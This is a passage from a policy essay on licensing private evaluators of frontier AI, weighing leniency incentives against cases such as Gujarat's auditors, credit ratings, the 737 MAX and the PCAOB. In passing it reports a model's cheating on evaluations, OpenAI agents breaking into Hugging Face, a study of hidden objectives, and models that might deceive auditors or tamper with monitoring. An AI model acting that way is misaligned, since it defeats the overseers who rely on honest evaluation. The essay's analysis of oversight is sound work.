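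A court that upholds a delegation decides only that the legislature was allowed to make it. The people affected may never have heard of the private body or agreed to the risks it accepts on their behalf. If a Connecticut official approved without scrutiny a chatbot's target of one harmful reply in 10,000, the approval might well be lawful, but it would not show whether the parents of distressed teenagers would accept that target.

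A delegation can be unlawful even if it produces good results. The horseracing Authority reports that racing deaths at tracks under its rules fell from 1.23 per 1,000 starts in 2023 to 0.90 in 2024. The decline is fair evidence that the Authority is useful, though other safety measures may have contributed. But the Fifth Circuit's objection concerns who may punish a trainer, and lower death rates do not answer it.

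Legislators can require more public involvement than the courts do. FINRA has to send most rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment before deciding whether to approve them. Connecticut could do the same with the risk targets that IVOs propose, and require the department to explain why it accepted each one. Companies and trade groups would probably send most of the comments, as they usually do in financial regulation, so the state might also have to pay for consumer groups to take part.

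## What happens when developers choose and pay their own evaluators?

A developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can usually hire a more lenient one. California's laws and Connecticut's pilot leave the choice to the developer. The FRONTIER Act would force the largest companies to hire an IVO, but they would still choose which one. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) considers letting developers choose the central flaw in the IVO model. An IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, so Weil expects competition to make IVOs more lenient, whereas supporters of the model expect it to make them better at their job.

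He thinks a liability shield makes the problem worse, because a developer protected from lawsuits has a reason to do only what its certificate requires and to look for a certifier that requires very little.

Weil's example of such a shield is SB 813, which he says "failed this session". He wrote that on July 29, 2026, a month before California's legislature passed the bill, which had lost its shield by then. His point about shields therefore applies to the March 2025 text and Ball's proposal, but not to the law Newsom signed. His point about who chooses and pays the evaluator applies to all three.

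An evaluator can face this pressure even if, like METR, it takes no fee for its assessments. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This is one person's account, and METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was critical, describing record levels of cheating. But the admission is more credible because an evaluator has little to gain from making it.

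### Three more clients

Suppose Alder, the small evaluator from the earlier examples, holds a licence that it could lose for being lenient. A reputation for leniency would bring it three more clients, each worth $2 million a year in profit. Losing the licence would cost it $20 million in future profit.

Leniency then earns Alder $6 million a year, but Alder loses $20 million if the government revokes its licence. If the chance of that in a given year is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $2 million and the expected net gain is $4 million. Leniency loses money on average only if the chance is above 30 per cent, because the expected loss is then more than $6 million.

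The threshold depends on these figures. If Alder would also lose an existing client by being strict, leniency is worth $8 million and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If instead Alder's licence were worth $60 million, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, so an established evaluator has more reason to be careful than a new one. Many people at Alder would also refuse to slant a report, however profitable it was. But if developers prefer lenient evaluators, the scrupulous ones will win less work and may eventually close.

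### What Gujarat's auditors reported

Lenient auditing is usually hard to detect because nobody measures the same thing independently. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. On paper, the safeguards looked strong. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the board caught an auditor filing inaccurate reports, it could withdraw the auditor's certificate and void the auditor's reports for other plants. Voiding those reports is close to Ball's rule for the clients of a certifier that loses its licence.

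Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

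- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

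The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers repeated readings at some of those plants too. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

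Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly on plants that had not hired them. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that Duflo helped to found, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, many of which still exceeded the limits afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

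The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued under the package, and two years is too short to know whether auditors and engineers would eventually have colluded.

For AI, the most useful finding is that the same firm wrote different reports depending on who had chosen and paid it. There is no obvious reason to expect software engineers to behave differently. Catching false reports by having a second team repeat the measurement would be much harder in AI. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar results, but two teams measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could get very different ones if they treated its cheating differently. A bonus for matching a second evaluator might also encourage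 AI evaluators to agree with each other instead of looking for new dangers. Gujarat's board could also punish plants for what the audits revealed, whereas California's AB 1405 does not require auditors to send their reports to the state.

### Garages with rivals nearby

Motorists in New York State must have their cars tested for emissions every year at a private garage of their choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and might take hundreds or thousands of dollars of repair work elsewhere.

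Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by a little under a tenth of a percentage point, after allowing for the cars' age, mileage and model. Because only 7 per cent of cars fail, this means that each extra competitor led the garage to pass about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had the largest effect. New garages, which had few loyal customers, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones.

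Bennett and colleagues could not assign rivals to garages at random, so something else about busy areas might explain the pattern. Two of their comparisons count against this. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. For cars built from 2001 onwards, the rules made it harder for a mechanic to fake a pass by wiping the car's computer, and competition had almost no effect on the results for these cars.

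That second comparison is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a test can withstand competition if it is hard to fake. But AI evaluators have few such tests and a lot of discretion. They also depend more on each client. An evaluator that angers OpenAI might lose a third of its income, while a garage that fails a car loses one driver among thousands. And nearly all AI evaluators are new, like the garages that relaxed their standards most readily.

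In 2010, New York suspended 109 garages' licences and revoked 66. The revocations affected fewer than 1 per cent of garages. Even if only one garage in ten was cheating, and all the revoked licences belonged to cheats, a cheating garage had less than a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence that year. The threshold for a garage may differ from Alder's 30 per cent, but a licensing system can run for years with revocation too rare to deter many licence holders.

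### Triple-A ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities, then chose and paid an agency to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could try another. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

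Some research suggests that the rating agencies were lenient, though bad ratings alone do not prove it, since the agencies may honestly have failed to see that house prices could fall nationwide at once. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams within one agency, one that rated new securities and brought in business, and another that monitored the securities afterwards. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, the monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' views predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had better information than its published ratings showed.

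Bennett and colleagues describe a study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn of what happened when a third credit rating agency became a serious competitor to the two that had dominated the market. Ratings went up and became less accurate. The two older agencies responded to the new rival even though they had been building their reputations for about a century.

I think the rating agencies are the closest of these cases to AI, although the evidence is less clear-cut than Gujarat's. A few large banks supplied much of the business, so each one mattered to an agency. The products were new and complicated. Failures were rare and came together, so an agency could be too generous for years before anyone could prove it. A high rating also brought legal advantages, because regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. A liability shield would similarly make an AI developer want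 the certificate even if nobody trusted the certifier.

However, investors who bought the securities lost their own money, and many were professionals who could have done their own checks. People hurt by a stolen or runaway AI model may never have heard of the company that made it, so they have even less chance to discipline its evaluator.

### Does a good name keep evaluators honest?

Supporters of private certification reply that an evaluator caught being lenient would lose its licence and its reputation, and that nobody would pay for a worthless certificate. Their favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American organisation whose mark appears on billions of electrical products. People trust the mark even though manufacturers pay UL to test their products.

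Weil answers that UL has an advantage over AI evaluators. People who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they want honest testing and manufacturers have a reason to pay for it. AI can hurt people who never bought it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was neither their developer nor a customer using them. A customer might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the risk falls on someone else.

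A trusted private mark like UL's depends on customers wanting honest testing, so it could work better for some AI dangers than for others. Parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager have the same reason to want an honest certificate as someone buying a toaster. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts would want to know whether the agent might empty them. Customers have far less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons or could be stolen, which are the dangers that frontier evaluators worry about most.

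Demand for UL's mark comes partly from regulation. American workplace safety rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be tested by an approved laboratory, such as UL, so a manufacturer that wants to sell such equipment to factories needs a recognised mark even if its customers don't ask for one.

Reputation has some effect even in a corrupt market. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. They also note that an auditor with few competitors has more to lose from a scandal, though they think recent American history shows that this is not enough by itself. The AI evaluation market has few competitors now. If Fathom, Hadfield and Clark get the larger market they want, each evaluator will have more rivals and so less to lose from a scandal.

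Gujarat and New York both had delicensing as a sanction. It might deter AI evaluators more, since there would be fewer of them to watch, but the threat works only if officials can recognise a lenient evaluation. Weil adds that a government with that much expertise would have less need of private evaluators.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Governments can discourage leniency by reducing what an evaluator gains from it or raising what it costs. The table shows how several remedies would change Alder's sum, assuming that rotation would reduce the extra clients from three to two. The other assumptions are that leniency raises the yearly chance of a serious accident among the clients by four percentage points, and that the accident would cost the evaluator $50 million or an insurer $500 million.

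| Arrangement | Yearly gain from leniency | Chance of losing the licence at which leniency stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose and pay | $6 million | 30% |
| A central fund pays, but developers still choose | $6 million | 30% |
| Developers choose, but must change evaluator every few years | $4 million | 20% |
| Developers choose, and victims can sue the evaluator | $4 million, after $2 million in expected claims | 20% |
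| The state assigns evaluators and a central fund pays | Nothing | Any chance at all |
| An insurer does the checking and pays the claims | A loss of $14 million, after $20 million in expected claims | Leniency never pays |

Having the state assign evaluators has the largest effect of the remedies that keep them in their present role, because evaluators can no longer win clients by being lenient. Gujarat's pollution board approved a permanent version of this reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds research on development programmes. Software now picks each plant's auditor at random, as J-PAL explains, so officials can't assign a lenient auditor to a factory they favour.

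In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. A panel convened by Newsom, whose four members include Hadfield, has suggested that California consider assigning evaluators to AI developers.

Random assignment would be awkward with so few developers. A draw could send a biosafety group to test a model's hacking skills, so officials would have to match evaluators to the work, which would restore some of the discretion that random assignment removes. New evaluators also need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated industries, and a term of two or three years might suit AI. Alder could still hope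 for a consulting contract or a job at Corvid later, so assignment also needs conflict-of-interest rules like those in AB 1405. And evaluators would no longer win extra work by doing very good work, unless the state found some way to reward it.

A central fund does little if developers still choose their evaluators. New York's garages charged a fixed price but still competed by being lenient, because drivers could choose among them. A fund is useful once someone else assigns the evaluators, because it stops a developer from delaying or cutting the fee of one it dislikes. But it would not remove the pressure that Saurous described, because METR depends on developers for access, not fees. A statute would also have to give evaluators a right to access the models.

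Rotating evaluators does not guarantee honest evaluations. Gujarat's auditors already had to leave a plant after three years, but this rule did not make them honest, because the next plant's owner also wanted a lenient auditor. Rotation may still help, since a new evaluator can expose what the last one missed. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it for the auditors of American public companies, but Congress did not require it. With rotation, an AI developer would have to teach each new evaluator its systems from the beginning and show its most valuable secrets to more people.

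Random rechecks do not change Alder's threshold, but they make the government more likely to reach it. Suppose officials have a second team repeat one evaluation in five, as in Gujarat, and Alder is lenient with all three of its new clients. The second team would have a 49 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those three evaluations. If Alder always lost its licence when that happened, leniency would not be worth the risk. But if the second team recognised a lenient evaluation only half the time, Alder's risk would fall to 27 per cent, and leniency would be worth it again.

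Lawsuits against evaluators would help only as far as an evaluator could pay. The table assumes that Alder could pay $50 million. If it had only $5 million, the amount it would expect to lose each year in claims from being lenient would fall from $2 million to $200,000, and the threshold would be 29 per cent, barely lower than with no lawsuits. A wealthy accounting firm would have more to fear. Heavy liability might drive out the small specialists who know most about AI, or make them refuse to give an opinion on anything difficult. The FRONTIER Act instead protects IVOs from nearly all claims. A middle course would make evaluators liable for assessments they knew were false, up to the amount of insurance that the state required them to carry.

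### Weil's insurers

Weil would give the checking to insurers, who lose money when it goes wrong. Frontier developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would pay the victims if a court held the developer responsible. Before agreeing to cover Corvid, an insurer could hire Alder to find out how dangerous Corvid's models were, and Alder would then answer to the insurer rather than Corvid. The insurer could also make the policy conditional on precautions, such as better protection against theft, and monitor Corvid while the policy ran.

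Fire insurers backed UL's predecessor, founded in 1894, because they had to pay when badly wired buildings burned down. American car insurers still fund an institute that crash-tests cars and rates how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. In Weil's account, these bodies are reliable because the people paying for the tests want accurate answers.

In the table, the insurer gains $6 million a year by being lenient but expects to pay an extra $20 million in claims, so it does not need a licensing official to keep it strict. Weil thinks this would make the government's job much simpler. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models were safe. Setting the minimum would still require estimating how much harm a model could do, but a rough figure would be better than none.

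Insurers have no long record of AI accidents to price from. Weil replies that they insured satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, by charging more where they were unsure. Developers would then have a financial reason to be open, since letting the insurer look closely could lower their price. He also expects yearly policies to keep up with AI development, with a new review whenever a developer started a major training run or released a model's inner workings for anyone to copy.

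More seriously, insurers pay for legal liability rather than for harm. In the earlier example, the claim against Corvid had only a 30 per cent chance of success, so an insurer would expect to pay less than a third of the damage. If courts made AI claims harder to win, insurance would become cheaper and insurers would have less reason to inspect. Weil's scheme therefore depends on strong liability law as much as Ball's depends on developers finding liability unpleasant.

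Insurers also do not always inspect carefully. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had done less to improve companies' security than many had hoped. Insurers competing for new business had often asked for little information. Weil accepts that making insurers bear the risk is not enough, and wants developers to pay part of each loss themselves so that they stay careful after buying a policy.

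The scheme does not work for losses too large for any insurer to pay. Suppose leniency raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion a year. But the insurer in the example never pays more than $500 million, so leniency adds only $500,000 to its expected costs, far less than the $6 million it earns by being lenient. For this kind of risk, the insurer has no better incentive to be strict than an auditor whom the developer pays.

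Weil admits this, and points out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, and he would make insurers liable for false ones. He would keep some direct public oversight of the largest dangers. He also suggests that courts award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened.

Another of his suggestions comes from nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each American reactor carries its own insurance, and after a serious accident at one reactor, the owners of all the others must contribute too. A similar rule would give Anthropic a financial stake in OpenAI's safety. But the nuclear fund comes to about $16 billion, and the act limits what the industry has to pay beyond that. A handful of AI companies could perhaps raise more, but not enough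 to cover the damage from a pandemic.

Finally, Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for security and containment, since the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face could also let a more dangerous system escape. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer has little reason to pay for months of expert testing against an attack that would probably never lead to a claim and would bankrupt the insurer if it did.

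## Can a government supervise evaluators who know more than it does?

Governments are turning to private evaluators largely because their officials know too little about frontier AI. But those officials still have to recognise when an evaluator does bad work, which takes much of the expertise they lack. Without it, they may grant licences based on how well the applications are written.

One reply is that supervising an evaluator is easier than testing a model. A hospital manager who cannot perform surgery can still count how many of a surgeon's patients die. Leicht, who had criticised Ball's scheme, makes a cautious version of this argument in a September 2026 essay. He thinks overseeing evaluators is "a bit easier" than overseeing the training of frontier models, but he calls it an open problem and accepts that the government would still need some capacity of its own.

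### When is a clean record informative?

Comparing outcomes works well for common harms. Suppose Alder, the fictional evaluator, certifies chatbots as safe for teenagers. If those chatbots cause 200 reported injuries a year and similar chatbots checked by a rival cause 100, an official has good reason to investigate Alder, even without understanding its tests.

A clean record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Suppose a careful evaluator's clients together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless evaluator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 per cent for the careful evaluator and about 90 per cent for the careless one. If an official initially thought she was equally likely to have licensed either kind, a clean decade would make her only 52 per cent sure that she had licensed the careful kind.

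Officials could learn more from near misses because they are more common. ITPro reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If even some of those incidents happened as he alleges, officials could ask which evaluators had warned of such behaviour. But officials can learn from a near miss only if someone notices and reports it, and a hacking incident reveals little about how well an evaluator tests for biological weapons.

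Officials could also plant faults for evaluators to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model from outside and could not see its training data, failed. Officials could understand the result of such a test, though an evaluator that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

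A fourth method is to have a second team repeat the work, as Gujarat did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Frontier AI Auditing* as a way to inspect auditors, and would also measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Both checks can be made before any accident happens. They are good at exposing laziness but not a blind spot that all the evaluators share. They are also expensive. If five developers each had two assessments a year at $1 million apiece, repeating one in five would cost $2 million a year.

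### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft manufacturers to do much of its certification work. Boeing employees acted as the agency's "authorised representatives" and checked their own company's designs against federal rules. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

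The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the crashes to Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, considered the FAA a captured regulator, one that had come to serve the industry it was supposed to police. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) explains that they also accused Boeing of deception. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators had concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

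Boeing had some of the knowledge that the FAA lacked. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns within the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately, according to Business Jet Traveler. One of Boeing's test pilots had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, although federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about this.

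An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, who judged their own employer's aircraft. But its government supervisor would also depend on others to pass on bad news. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by sending IVOs' reports straight to the government, but California's laws would not.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. An AI developer could similarly meet every requirement of a weak standard, and its evaluator could truthfully report that it had.

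Commercial flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers, so delegation seemed to work. That record made it harder to see how little the agency knew about particular designs. The FAA had also kept enough inspectors to take some of the work back. In November 2019 it told Boeing that its own staff would make the final safety check on each new MAX before delivery. A government with no AI testers of its own could not take work back from private evaluators in this way.

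### Auditing the auditors after Enron

Accounting is a more encouraging example. Before 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another's work. Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal in December 2001, and a month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that its rival Deloitte had given it a favourable review. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, to set standards for auditors, inspect them and punish those who break the rules.

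The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But the inspectors found these problems without waiting for the companies to collapse, and an AI supervisor would also need to find poor evaluations before a failure exposed them.

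Some evidence also suggests that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in America. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

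Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the body, as a nonprofit, could pay more than the civil service does. It could then hire people who would otherwise work for evaluators or developers, which would reduce the knowledge gap. It could also fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To prevent capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove them.

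The PCAOB has had an easier job than an AI supervisor would. It can check audits against detailed accounting and auditing rules, and it can recruit from thousands of experienced accountants. Its budget, about $400 million in 2025, is also much larger than that of any American AI testing body, though the PCAOB oversees far more firms than an AI supervisor would.

Hiring from the industry has its own risks. KPMG, another large audit firm, recruited PCAOB employees, and some of its staff used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI supervisor would hire from a much smaller pool of experts, so the person inspecting Alder one year might apply for a job there the next.

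### Would anyone revoke a large evaluator's licence?

Arthur Andersen's collapse shows the risk of punishing an auditor severely. Prosecutors charged the firm in 2002 over the destruction of Enron documents, and more than 1,000 public companies had to find new auditors. Most went to the four large firms that were left. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year prosecutors let KPMG avoid a conviction over illegal tax shelters by paying $456 million and accepting an outside monitor. Many observers thought the government feared reducing the four large firms to three.

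AI has fewer evaluators to spare. Leicht describes METR as the closest to one that can both work inside a developer and investigate incidents. Suppose the government has licensed three IVOs, and one of them, Alder, checks three of the five largest developers while its two rivals check one each. If Alder loses its licence, the rivals must take on its three clients, and they will need months to learn how each one works. Until then, the government has to leave those developers unchecked or find some other way to restrain them.

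Alder knows this too, so the threat of revocation deters Alder less than it would a small evaluator with one client. Under Ball's rule, revocation would end legal protection for all of Alder's clients, making an official even more reluctant to act. The FRONTIER Act requires revocation in certain circumstances, but an official who fears the consequences can be slow to find that those circumstances exist.

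Smaller penalties would be more believable. A supervisor could fine Alder, stop it from taking new clients or make another evaluator review its work. Licensing rules could also require each IVO to keep records that a successor could use. These measures would not create more evaluators, but the penalties would let officials punish an evaluator before its failures became serious enough to justify closing it.

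### What evaluators and supervisors need to see

An honest, competent evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors might find a company's main public model well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with access to more of the company's systems. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers would know how far to rely on an audit.

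| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of outside access to one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that are hard to draw out, hidden training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the workings of important systems, with internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
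| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and software, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to become practical by the middle of the year and thought the third might be possible in early 2027 if developers and others invested quickly. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of the group work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if auditing expanded,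 but those organisations also know better than most what they can see with their current access.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much time matters. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An official who read only the final report would have seen even less of the evidence than the researchers did.

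OpenAI's newer pilot allows more time. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, with access to unreleased models and relevant training data, which resembles the second assurance level. But NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that none of the pilot's evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

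According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from unfounded gossip, but it could also keep the public from hearing concerns like the one Boeing's employee raised in 2016. Apollo is still allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

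Supervisors need their own access to audits. At the third assurance level, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Officials in California would not routinely see even the findings, though they need them to judge an auditor's work.

In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the logic behind California's SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California must strengthen its evaluators and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, because otherwise the state would have to trust companies without verifying much of what they claim.

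The careers of people who worked on that study illustrate the competition for experts. One writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has moved to OpenAI.

### Is the federal testing centre independent?

The federal government already has a testing body that could supply some of the expertise needed to supervise evaluators. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026).

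CAISSI has had trouble keeping a leader. The White House asked one director to resign within days of his arrival in April, his replacement left after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it on an acting basis. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented an executive order. It was still not publishing them in November.

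Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, had earlier described a plan for three senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In 2025 Kratsios said that the Biden administration had "hijacked" the centre's parent institute by turning it into a safety-testing agency, and that the institute should concentrate on standards and measurement, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*.

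Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders answer that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. An official quoted by The Information blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. There is also good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model hacks computers might help criminals. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding results for security or to shield companies.

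This matters for licensing because the FRONTIER Act would place its Under Secretary in the same department. A well-informed official could still go easy on a lenient evaluator if the White House wanted her to. More expertise would not prevent this, but publishing the reasons for each licensing decision would make such favours easier to notice.

### Does outsourcing weaken the state?

Leicht's worry that private governance would leave governments with too little expertise of their own also appears in his Dispatch article *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (July 2025). He warned that lawmakers would grow complacent, and pointed out that the rating agencies faced serious scrutiny only after the 2008 crisis.

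By September 2026 he wanted the government to empower private evaluators immediately. He still thought the state needed expertise, but he believed it currently had too little to do the job and that agencies were fighting over who should control AI policy. Experts hired by one agency might be sidelined if another won, whereas private evaluators could work for whichever agency won. He also thought private researchers inside AI companies would be less intrusive than government officials.

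Both arguments can be right. A government that needs help this year has to get it from people who already know how to test models, but if it never trains its own evaluators, it will still need help in ten years. CAISI's small budget shows that weak capacity alone has not led the federal government to pay for more. It does not show that outsourcing caused the weakness, since no federal licensing scheme exists yet.

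A licensing law could require evaluators to help train their supervisors. For example, it could charge a fee that pays for government testers, place some of them on evaluators' teams, and have them repeat part of each assessment. This would cost more than reading reports, and some of those testers would leave for better pay. But the government would still have a few people who had recently tested a frontier model.

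### Would the public have reason to trust a licensed evaluator?

Scharpf and Schmidt's tests, described earlier, are whether the affected people have a say, whether the process is fair and open, and whether the results are good. Licensing can do better than private governance on the first test if elected officials set the acceptable level of risk. Hadfield and Freedman argue that a private body's standard reflects only its members' views, while a government's reflects a public decision. By that reasoning, the FRONTIER Act does fairly well because Congress would set the basic standard, though the IVOs would interpret it. SB 813 does worse because California approves the evaluators without setting an outcome.

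On the second test, the schemes differ mainly in what the public can see. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could read a redacted report on Corvid, the fictional developer. A Californian might learn only that Alder had registered, not what it found at Corvid. The third test is the hardest to apply, because none of these schemes has been running long enough to show whether it prevents harm, and a record free of catastrophes would prove little anyway.

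Americans want more AI regulation but have little faith in the government to provide it. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Hadfield and Freedman. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Fathom's own survey found support for stronger oversight but conflicted views about how far to go, Axios reported.

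These findings do not show how people would feel about a licensed private evaluator. They might welcome an evaluator who works for neither the government nor the developer. Or they might distrust Alder because Corvid chose it and a government they already distrust licensed it.

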